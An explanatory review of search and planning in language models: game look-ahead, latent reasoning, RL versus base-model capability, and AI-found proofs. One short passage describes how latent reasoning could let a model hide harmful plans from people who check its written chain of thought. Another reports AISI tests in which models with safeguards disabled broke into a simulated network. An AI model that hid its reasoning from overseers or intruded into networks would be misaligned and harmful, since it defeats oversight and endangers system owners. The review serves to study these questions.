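These models search in the sense that they propose several moves, evaluate where each one leads and choose between them. The search is about one move deep, like that of AlphaZero's value network when it plays without tree search. It can still detect threats, because the position after a move shows whether the opponent has three in a row, and models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often. But such a shallow search would tend to miss a strategy that looks bad at first and helps only several moves later.

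Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep lines may be sensible. A model that often makes mistakes when it works out positions several moves ahead could do worse by relying on them. Or the models may ignore deep lines because training never taught them to carry values back from later positions to earlier ones. Schultz and colleagues' chess model learned from texts that did this, and it played better when it wrote out larger searches. So a language model can use written look-ahead, but writing long chains of thought doesn't guarantee that it will.

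Reinforcement learning on a game can improve a model's moves without a clear sign of deeper planning. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe, using GRPO and the best moves found by exhaustive search. The trained models found a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.4% to 8.0% for untrained models required to answer in the same format. Training made the stage of the game much more prominent in the best model's activations, but strategic facts, such as whether a player must block, stayed faint.

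The model also chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored versions of a board less than 58% of the time, which would be surprising if it were working out the consequences of each move. The analysis of activations is less conclusive, because it shows which information is prominent rather than which the model uses. These models are also far smaller than most of those in the four-in-a-row tournament, so although both studies found shallow play, the cause may differ.

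### Reasoning without words

In *latent reasoning*, a network uses its final activations directly as its next input instead of first turning them into a word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that this is attractive because a written word commits the model to one option, while a list of activations could hold several possible next steps at once. The developers of Coconut, an influential method of this kind, therefore compared it to breadth-first search.

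In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found a case in which latent reasoning did learn to search. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch on lists of statements such as "A is B". Given a starting name and two candidates, the model had to say which candidate the statements lead to. During training the correct chain had three to six links, and in the hardest test it had seven to twelve. The two versions that took six latent steps before answering were the most accurate on the longer chains. The version that wrote out its steps was the least accurate on them, though it had done well on chains of the training length.

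To see how the latent steps worked, the researchers changed the links at one point in the chain so that the other candidate became correct. They then copied the activations of one latent step from the changed problem into a run on the original. In the version whose answer could draw only on its latent steps, this could switch the answer from an early step onwards if the change was near the start of the chain, but only at later steps if it was further along. This is what one would expect if the network were working outwards from the starting name, sometimes covering more than one link per step. It had learned a reusable search procedure from the answers alone, without being shown a worked solution.

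This seems to contradict the corridor experiment, where written steps made the problem easy. The difference probably comes from what the models learned to write. In the corridors, they learned to trace the route back from the charger, and each room on that route leads to only one next room. Cheng and Zhang's model learned to write the shortest correct chain, beginning at the starting name, so it had to pick the right first link before it had explored anything. Its training texts contained only the finished chains, without the search or any dead ends. The model learned a shortcut instead. It favoured names that few statements led to and many led away from, which were usually right in training.

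*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reaches a much less favourable conclusion about latent reasoning on problems of the same family. In a trained Coconut model, the final answer dominated the activations from the first latent step, with no sign of the intermediate links. The latent steps turned a wrong answer into a right one in only 17 of 500 test problems (3.4%). The number of layers may explain much of the difference from Cheng and Zhang's results. Their transformers had four layers, and in the 2026 study, networks with two or four layers did progress from link to link, while networks with eight or twelve did not. A deeper network may be able to find the answer in its first pass, which would make the latent steps unnecessary.

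More latent steps don't always help either. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) finds that they improve the answer while the model's leading candidates are still getting better, but that further steps can then undo some of the gain.

Latent reasoning also matters for safety. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis argue that if models must write down any long plan, people can check the text for harmful plans. A model that searched well through latent steps would weaken that check. So far the clearest evidence for this kind of search comes from tiny networks trained only on one kind of puzzle.

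### The dispute over whether language models can plan

Chen and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether a system that writes one word after another can search systematically or go back and correct its mistakes. Skeptics point to failures on simple planning tests, while the other camp points to the success of reasoning models in competitive programming, mathematics and games.

Language models' scores on planning tests have risen quickly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests them on 360 new problems, of eight types taken from an international competition for planning programs. Each problem lists the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal, and a separate program checks every step of the answer. Without software tools, GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1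 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planner, which uses explicit search and had up to 30 minutes per problem.

The researchers also replaced every name in the problems with a random string, so that words like "truck" or "drive" couldn't serve as hints. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. It recognized some of the disguised problems, including Sokoban, from their structure, but it did nearly as well as before on most of the types it didn't recognize. Early claims that language models can't plan at all are therefore out of date, at least if planning means producing a long sequence of actions that works. Conventional planners still need far less computing power and are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

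A long plan doesn't always require a deep search. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works, and a model can follow it for hundreds of steps without comparing alternatives. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models did especially well on types of problem with repetitive actions. In Sokoban, where a careless move can make a problem unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems and the best conventional planner solved 22. This pattern has exceptions, such as Floortile, where robots painting a floor can block their own way but Gemini still came out ahead by 25 to 21.

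The competition results and the four-in-a-row results are therefore compatible. A model can carry out a long plan with a method it knows, yet make little use of look-ahead in a game where an opponent can upset any fixed method. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also newer than the models in the four-in-a-row tournament, which all came out by the end of 2025, and it may look further ahead than they did.

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares the written reasoning of four recent models on mathematics problems and finds that they differ mainly in how much they write. Anthropic's Opus and especially its Sonnet write out many more intermediate steps than OpenAI's Astra. A short chain of thought could mean that a model does more planning inside each forward pass, or that it has learned a more direct method and has less to plan. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to repeat the deletion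 experiment on complete chains of thought, which the companies behind most leading models don't release.

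## Whether reinforcement learning adds strategies the base model lacked

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so it learned all its strategies through reinforcement learning. A reasoning model starts from a base model whose training text already included many worked solutions. When reinforcement learning then makes it much better at mathematics, the model may have learned new strategies, or it may only have become more likely to choose the right strategy from those it had already learned from text.

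Developers train reasoning models largely through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem. The program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. This method provides no worked solutions, and the program does not grade the reasoning.

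To find out what the training added, researchers usually compare the model before and after by *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem that a model solves with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries. A single try will almost certainly fail, making the model look unable to solve it. But the solution appears in about 64% of batches of 1,024 tries (1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 0.64), so in this sense the base model has the strategy even though it rarely uses it.

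Sampling many answers and keeping one that passes the checker is a simple form of explicit search, in which the policy generates candidates and the checker tests them. A base model's pass@1,024 therefore measures the share of problems this search could solve with 1,024 samples, while pass@1 is the share the policy solves in one attempt, without search.

### Base models catch up when they get more tries

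Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions of them trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. At k = 1, the trained versions did better. As k rose to the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9% at k = 128.

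Longer training made the contrast sharper. These are the results of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 821 competition problems it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained models also solved few problems that the models they started from had missed. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, one trained model solved 19, all among the 23 that its base model solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues checked by hand that the base models weren't just guessing. Of 25 school-level problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries, 24 had at least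 one answer with valid reasoning.

They conclude that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can do. Their data are stronger evidence that training brings no gain than that it causes a loss. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the same 821 problems, three of the trained models scored slightly above the base model at k = 256 and three slightly below. On an easier benchmark, all six scored slightly above it.

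*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale, for 29 school-level problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got them wrong before training and right afterwards when judged by its single most probable answer, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. Most of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

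### Strategies from a stronger model

*Distillation* trains a model to imitate solutions that a stronger model wrote. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. It beat its base model at every k they tried, so distillation had extended the range of problems it could solve. But a model can only learn a strategy this way if the stronger model already has it, so distillation can't explain how any model first found a strategy.

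Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, looked at the solutions themselves. They sampled 256 answers to each problem and grouped answers with similar text, to count how many distinct solutions a model produced. On AIME 2024, models with 1.5 billion parameters gave these averages per problem:

| Training | Distinct correct solutions | Distinct wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
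| None (base model) | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| Distillation | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 |

Reinforcement learning mostly removed wrong solutions, while distillation added correct ones. On two other competitions, reinforcement learning after distillation also removed a large share of the correct solutions. Solutions were grouped by shared sequences of characters, though, so two that use the same strategy in different words may count as distinct.

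### A few words in every hundred

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) measured how often reinforcement learning changes a model's choice of the next token. They had base models solve mathematics problems and recorded which token the trained version would have chosen at each position. The two models disagreed at only about 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain about the next token. Where they disagreed, the trained model usually chose the base model's second most likely token. They write that the trained model's choice was never outside the base model's top five, but their table shows that it was at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.

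When the base model's token was replaced with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed, the base model's accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model. This was inevitable because both models always chose their most probable token, so replacing every token on which they disagreed reproduced the trained model's text.

Akgül and colleagues also found that random replacements at the same positions didn't help. They then built a substitute for reinforcement learning that trains a model only at uncertain positions in a few hundred of its own earlier answers. On mathematics benchmarks, it matched or exceeded models that had gone through full reinforcement learning, at roughly a thousandth of the training cost. In these cases, much of the gain from reinforcement learning seems to come from selecting better among options to which the base model already gave a reasonable probability.

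However, a few token choices that are each fairly likely can together make a solution that the base model would almost never write. In a text of 1,000 tokens, changing 2% of them means changing 20. If the base model gave each of the 20 preferred tokens a probability of 20%, it would choose all 20 about once in 10^14 attempts. Other wordings could carry out the same strategy, so the strategy itself need not be that rare. But finding each token near the top of the base model's list doesn't show that the model could find the whole solution in practice. The low-compute substitute also trains only on problems that the base model sometimes solves, so it can't be used to test whether reinforcement learning helps with the others.

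### Evidence for new abilities

The ProRL project of 2025 continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. Its developers reported that their 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve problems that its starting model could not solve even with many tries. Wu and colleagues, who proved the theorem about a base model's support, tested the ProRL model independently. On a hard graph-colouring task, it answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. On a task of counting animals' legs, it led by 28% to 4% at the first attempt, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model led by 40% to 30%. Wu and colleagues found that training had extended the range of solvable problems on some tasks, but more often the starting model caught up when given more attempts. As Matsutani and colleagues point out, ProRL's starting model had been distilled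 from DeepSeek-R1, so it already had strategies from that model.

The case for new abilities is clearer when researchers control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters 25 small functions that change a string of letters. For example, func_16 removes immediate repeats, so "aab" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts each letter in quotation marks. The names are meaningless and the model no longer saw the definitions during reinforcement learning, so it had to remember what each function does.

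The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another, such as func_15(func_16("aab")), and tested it on functions not used in this stage. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on combinations of three functions and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four, although the model had trained only on combinations of two. Reinforcement learning on single functions led to almost no success on combinations of three or more. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the two-function problems barely helped with longer combinations either.

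The skill partly carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic steps of Countdown, but had practised combining steps only on strings, solved 35% of a harder set of puzzles.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives a more extreme case. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems in the Manufactoria-HAS family of puzzles, with 128 tries at each problem. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them.

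### Combined steps that pretraining never contained

These experiments start from models trained on huge amounts of text, which may contain examples of the supposedly new skill. Abdulsalam and colleagues removed this uncertainty by pretraining a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language. The language has 20 letters and rules that replace a letter with a string or the string with the letter. The pretraining data consisted of long random chains of single replacements in both directions.

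During reinforcement learning, the model received a string and had to shrink it to the letter that the researchers had built it from. It earned a reward of 1 if its steps were in the right format and it ended with the right letter, whether or not each step followed the rules. The model could write only 256 tokens, which was too few to shrink the string one rule at a time in most of the five difficulty groups.

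Because the researchers knew all the rules, a program could classify every step the model took. The examples in this table assume a language in which "ae" shrinks to "c", "bc" to "a" and "dff" to "b":

| Kind of step | Example | What the step does |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | ae → c | Applies one rule |
| Macro | bae → a | Applies two or more rules in sequence: "ae" becomes "c", then "bc" becomes "a" |
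| Parallel | dffae → bc | Applies separate rules to different parts of the string at once |
| Spurious | ae → b | Follows from no combination of rules |

Pretraining contained only primitive steps. With 1,024 tries per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems in the easiest group, 3 in the next and 1 in the third. It solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems in those two groups with 16 tries, even though this training included only the three easier groups.

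At first, the model's successful answers consisted mainly of primitive steps, which became more reliable. Macro steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered primitive steps after about 12,500. Parallel steps came later. By the end, most macro steps repeated combinations that the model had found earlier in training and could use as shortcuts on new problems.

### Learning from failures

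Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with *rejection fine-tuning*, which samples answers to the same problems, discards the failures, and trains the model to imitate the successes. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first, but the gains then levelled off. It also led the model to try many shortcuts, but far more of them were spurious than with GRPO.

A spurious step can appear in a successful answer because the checker tests only the format and the last letter. GRPO can still make such a step rarer, because it favours steps that are more common in successes than in failures. For example, suppose two of eight answers succeed, and a spurious step occurs in one of the two successes (50%) and five of the six failures (83%). GRPO then makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the two successes, one of which contains the step, and trains the model to copy it.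 GRPO's advantage therefore came from using the failures to tell good shortcuts from bad ones, not from trying more shortcuts.

The order of the pretraining examples mattered too. In one test, when the researchers kept the share of shrinking steps about the same but made them follow one another less often, reinforcement learning produced far fewer macro and parallel steps. The base model needed pretraining on several shrinking steps in a row before reinforcement learning could compress them into one.

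### From the artificial language to Qwen3-4B

An artificial language with fixed letters can't show whether a model has learned a general operation or memorized particular strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B, a general language model, to simplify logic circuits. They gave the circuit's operations made-up names and first taught the model to remove one operation at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

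The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in four groups of 40, with 16 tries per problem. All of these problems were too long to solve one operation at a time. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 tries per problem. Every successful solution used at least one valid combined step and did not rely on an invalid one.

The names of the variables changed from problem to problem, so the model could not simply repeat a string. In all 42 test circuits where they fit, it correctly applied the two kinds of shortcut that training had required. It also used a third, related shortcut in 7 of 9 circuits, although nobody had demonstrated it and training had never required it. A fourth useful shortcut, which replaces "(X and Y) or X" with X, has a different structure, and the model used it in none of 11 circuits.

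The problems in both experiments were hard because of the length limit. Each problem can be solved with steps the starting model already knew, and training taught the model to write such solutions more compactly. This is useful, because people and machines often solve hard problems by turning a familiar series of steps into a single one, but it differs from discovering a fact or operation that the known steps don't contain.

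### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of problems. If a base model already solves nearly everything in 256 tries, pass@256 has almost no room to rise. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a problem a model solves once in eight tries already has a pass@256 of practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't improve the figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and therefore less likely to solve other problems.

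In their own experiment, most of the training went to problems of this kind. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model solved some problems it had previously failed, but failed more that it had previously solved. Luck probably accounts for some of these changes, since a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 tries will go unsolved in 77% of batches of 256. But when Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. They gave wrong answers a negative reward, so the model could learn from these problems by making its failed attempts less likely.

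Training problems can also be too hard for reinforcement learning to help. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports gains at pass@128 only when pretraining had not already covered the task well and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. This is consistent with how policy gradient training works, since it needs occasional successes to reinforce.

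Whether reinforcement learning adds a strategy also depends on whether the model already knows its parts and whether training rewards combining them. Sun and colleagues, who created the OMEGA problems, took pairs of mathematical skills and trained models on each skill separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that training on single skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them, although training on combined tasks improves the single skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4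 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a case where rewarding combinations was not enough. Their model had learned to solve single arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems produced no improvement unless the model had first been trained on worked examples of chains of two. They note that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. The reason may be that Yuan and colleagues rewarded combinations of two functions, which their model could already get right fairly often, whereas chains of three to five problems may have been too long for the model to solve even once.

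| Experiment | Combinations studied before reinforcement learning | What reinforcement learning rewarded | Success on longer combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Single functions | Almost none |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Two functions | 30% with three, 15% with four |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Three to five problems | No improvement |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two problems | Three to five problems | Large improvement |

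Training length has a less consistent effect. The combined steps in the artificial language became common only after thousands of rounds, so a short experiment would have missed them. But Yue et al. and Chen et al. both found that pass@256 fell as training continued. More training seems to help when the problems stay slightly too hard for the model, but it seems to narrow the range of problems the model can solve when it keeps training on ones it can already solve.

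The two sides also mean different things by "new". A language model gives every possible text some probability, so none of these experiments shows training making an impossible answer possible. Yue and colleagues count a strategy as new only if the base model doesn't produce it within hundreds or thousands of tries. Abdulsalam and colleagues count it as new if the base model doesn't produce it in practice, even if the model knows all the parts. By either standard, the artificial language is a good example of a learned policy that does more than repeat complete solutions from its earlier training.

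The evidence that reinforcement learning adds new kinds of step is much weaker. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also taught models to solve equations by working forward from the start or backward from the result. Models that had seen both methods learned from reinforcement learning when to use each, and their accuracy on longer problems rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. Models that had seen only the forward method did not discover the backward one, though nothing prevented them from doing so, and their accuracy stayed at about 11% on the problems that suit it. In the OMEGA experiments, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases on problems that required a different way of looking at the question.

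### Larger training runs

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a later conference presentation, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern for Magistral-medium, a reasoning model from mid-2025 that they describe as near the frontier. They limited their conclusion to the methods then used in open research. They said that reinforcement learning for language models may not yet have produced an "AlphaGo moment" like move 37, but that it might with larger models, more varied problems, feedback on unfinished solutions, or training in which the model uses tools and learns from the results.

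The smaller experiments suggest that scale could change the outcome. A stronger base model has more component skills that training can combine, and it occasionally solves harder problems, which gives reinforcement learning successes to reinforce. Longer training on progressively harder problems could then build new combinations from earlier ones. But a larger base model also has more strategies for training to select from, so a large gain in accuracy wouldn't by itself show that training had produced new ones. To tell whether it had, researchers would need to sample the base model many times on the same problems.

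### Limits of counting successes

Even then, pass@k would not prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt fails 1,024 times in a row about 90% of the time. So the zeros in the two hardest groups of the artificial language show only that solutions were rare.

A high score can be equally misleading when a model gets many tries, because it may have guessed some of the answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems in 1,024 tries and more than 99.9% in 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that, with 8,192 tries, ProRL's starting model reached 93.3% on AIME 2024 and the trained model reached 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Programming problems with thorough tests are better evidence, because a program is much less likely to pass them by luck.

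Pass@k also counts solved problems rather than strategies, so it can't show whether a model has learned a new method for a problem it could already solve. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) instead tracked the structure of a model's solutions to Countdown. With the numbers 8, 2, 3 and 1, a model can reach a target of 24 with either (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) or 2 × (3 + (1 + 8)). The first solution splits the work into two equal parts, while the second nests one sum inside another on the right. During reinforcement learning, models mastered balanced structures like the first before deeply nested ones, and continued to have trouble with structures that nest to the right. They also learned some structures that had not appeared in training.

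## New results by AI in mathematics and security, and how they were found

In small experiments, researchers can control what a model knows before training. They can't do this with working systems, but in 2026 those systems began to find results that experts had sought for decades. Such a result can come from a well-trained policy, a search through many alternatives, or the people who set up the work. It is useful evidence about policies and planners only if we know something about how the system found it.

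### Searching for proofs with Lean

Most of these results are proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. A Lean proof is a series of commands that do things like apply a known theorem or split a problem into cases. After each command, Lean either shows what remains to prove or reports an error.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game and plays it much as AlphaZero plays chess. A network suggests commands and estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search tries the suggestions, and Lean computes the result of each one. When a command splits a problem into cases, the program has to prove every case, so the search rates that branch by its hardest case. DeepMind trained the network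 on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean, and used the proofs that the search found as training examples.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates a huge number of variants, trains on them for days, and then returns to the original. This is training because it changes the network's parameters, but like planning, it serves one specific problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest one, after people translated the problems into Lean by hand.

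AlphaProof's commands can include a formula or an object that appears nowhere in the problem, whereas a Go program chooses from a fixed list of moves. AlphaProof's search can therefore reach a new kind of step if the network generates one.

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system from 2025, searches for computer programs instead of proofs. Language models propose changes to a program, a checker runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes.

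### Two proofs from November 2026

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a statement about polynomials with consequences for quantum computing. In PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the researchers picture a polynomial as a dial connected to on-off switches. One of their examples has four switches, each worth 1 when on and 0 when off:

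f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The *influence* of a switch is the squared change in the dial's reading when that switch is flipped, averaged over all settings. Flipping switch 4 always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Switch 3 has an influence of 0.01. Switches 1 and 2 each change the reading by 0.2 half the time, so each has an influence of 0.02. The theorem covers every such dial whose reading stays between 0 and 1. However many switches the dial has, at least one has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the reading and d is the largest number of switches multiplied together in one term.

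A quantum computer that looks at its input T times answers "yes" with a probability that is a polynomial of this kind, with d at most 2T. An ordinary computer can estimate this probability by repeatedly looking up the most influential remaining bit until the rest barely matter. The theorem implies that the number of looks the ordinary computer needs grows like a fixed power of T. So for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one. The best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers, is unaffected because it depends on inputs with a hidden repeating pattern.

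PSI's research system ran several instances of a non-public Anthropic model. On the third day it had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the effort, and four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the proof and wrote a shorter explanation of it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, says he doesn't know how much the research system contributed compared with the model inside it.

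The human contribution is clearer in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as Lean code, without a paper, and independent checks confirmed it.

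The proof descends from Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which the task is to limit how many points a curve can have. Stepanov's method constructs a function that is zero at each of the curve's N points, and zero m times over at each. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so

N ≤ D / m

With D = 1,000 and m = 10, the curve has at most 100 points. The difficulty is that whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

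Alpöge had been working with Claude since early October to combine two ideas from a simplified setting. Alpöge chose the setting in which they might carry over to the full problem, and Claude then did more and more of the work. Claude proposed imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of *theta lifts*, known operations that each turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this length to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge released the proof before mastering all the mathematics around it.

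### Ten billion billion curves

An *elliptic curve* is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are both fractions, and can make new ones from old ones. For example, the line through (−1, 4) and (2, 5) meets the curve y² = x³ + 17 again at (−8/9, 109/27). A curve's *rank* is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to produce all these solutions in this way.

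Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* traces the recent records for the rank of a curve. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude took days to beat a record that had taken mathematicians years. Klagsbrun, Elkies and the amateur number theorist Samuel Li later found two curves of rank at least 32, and a team at the University of Sydney found a third. Li estimates that the searchers have examined about 10^19 curves.

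Checking a record takes far less work than finding one. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), a page on the mathematician Andrej Dujella's site, gives the equation of one record curve and 32 points. Anyone can check whether the points satisfy the equation and are independent. To test independence, the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard entry for *curve #302*, one of Howell's rank-31 curves, lists the regulator, a number that would be zero if one of the points depended on the others. These checks prove that the rank is at least 32 for the first curve and at least 31 for the second, but either rank could be higher.

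All the new curves come from the technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a certain surface to produce curves that are unusually likely to have a high rank. Even among these curves, the search found only three of rank 32 or more. Elkies's technique directed the search to promising curves, much as a policy's prior directs a tree search to promising branches. Li has since found several other surfaces that work similarly well.

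### Trying things instead of predicting them

A system can also search by acting and seeing what happens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, to test whether models could break into a system they had not seen before. The network's designers reviewed its security and did not deliberately leave a way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI found that the two Astra models did original security research. AISI had switched off their safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

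A model in this position can't accurately predict how an unfamiliar network will respond, but it can try something, read the response, and use it to choose the next attempt. The environment serves as a perfect world model because the consequences it returns are the true ones. The robot whose world model lacks the fact that keys open doors could find its charger in the same way. If somebody carried it back to the start with a full battery after each failure, it could drive the 27 routes one by one until one worked, which would take at most 81 real moves and no predictions.

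This kind of search works only if failures have minor consequences and can be undone, and if the system can recognize a success. In Lean, a rejected command does no harm, but a robot that breaks its only key can't start again. In a network with active defenders, a failed attempt might raise an alarm, so success in Zero Energy doesn't show that the same trial and error would work there.

### Where current systems search

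In systems built around language models, search can happen in four places:

| Where | What produces the options | What evaluates them |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | The network's internal computation | The same computation |
| Chain of thought | Text the model writes for itself | The model's own judgement |
| Repeated attempts with tools | Actions the model takes | The response of Lean, a test program or a real environment |
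| Outer program | Many runs of one or more models | A checker, a trained value estimate or another model |

The evidence for search is weakest in the first two rows. Language models sometimes choose a rhyme before writing the line, and when playing four-in-a-row, they made little use of the deeper moves they wrote down. Tools can make up for shallow look-ahead, because a model that runs a test doesn't have to predict the result. Feedback also makes repeated attempts more useful than independent samples, because an agent that reads an error message may do better on its next try.

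AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve belong in the last row. PSI's system ran several copies of a model, so it probably belongs there too, although it may also have relied heavily on long chains of thought and feedback from Lean. The AISI agents made repeated attempts, using tools. In Alpöge's work with Claude, a person chose which direction to pursue, which is part of the job of an outer program.

The trained network in each of these systems is still a learned policy, and the search would be hopeless without a good one. If every step of a proof had ten options, 10^19 attempts, the number of curves in the rank search, would cover all proofs of 19 steps, but Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines of Lean. Lean can reject invalid steps but not valid ones that don't help prove the theorem, so the policy has to suggest useful steps often enough for the search to succeed.

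Current systems combine learned policies with explicit search. A language model that answers immediately is close to a pure learned policy, but the same model becomes part of an explicit search when it can generate several attempts and choose among them by their results. The question of what a model can find is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how many attempts the model gets and what it can test them against.

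### How new the results are

The rank records come mostly from applying an old method on a much larger scale. Dujella told Quanta Magazine that AI now really participates in the search, but that a human constructed the geometric object behind the records two decades ago. When the curves of rank 30 and 31 appeared, Lewis Combes of the Sydney team half-expected new records every week from some unpublished method for producing arbitrarily high ranks. They didn't come, and Combes sees no sign that any human or computer has such a method.

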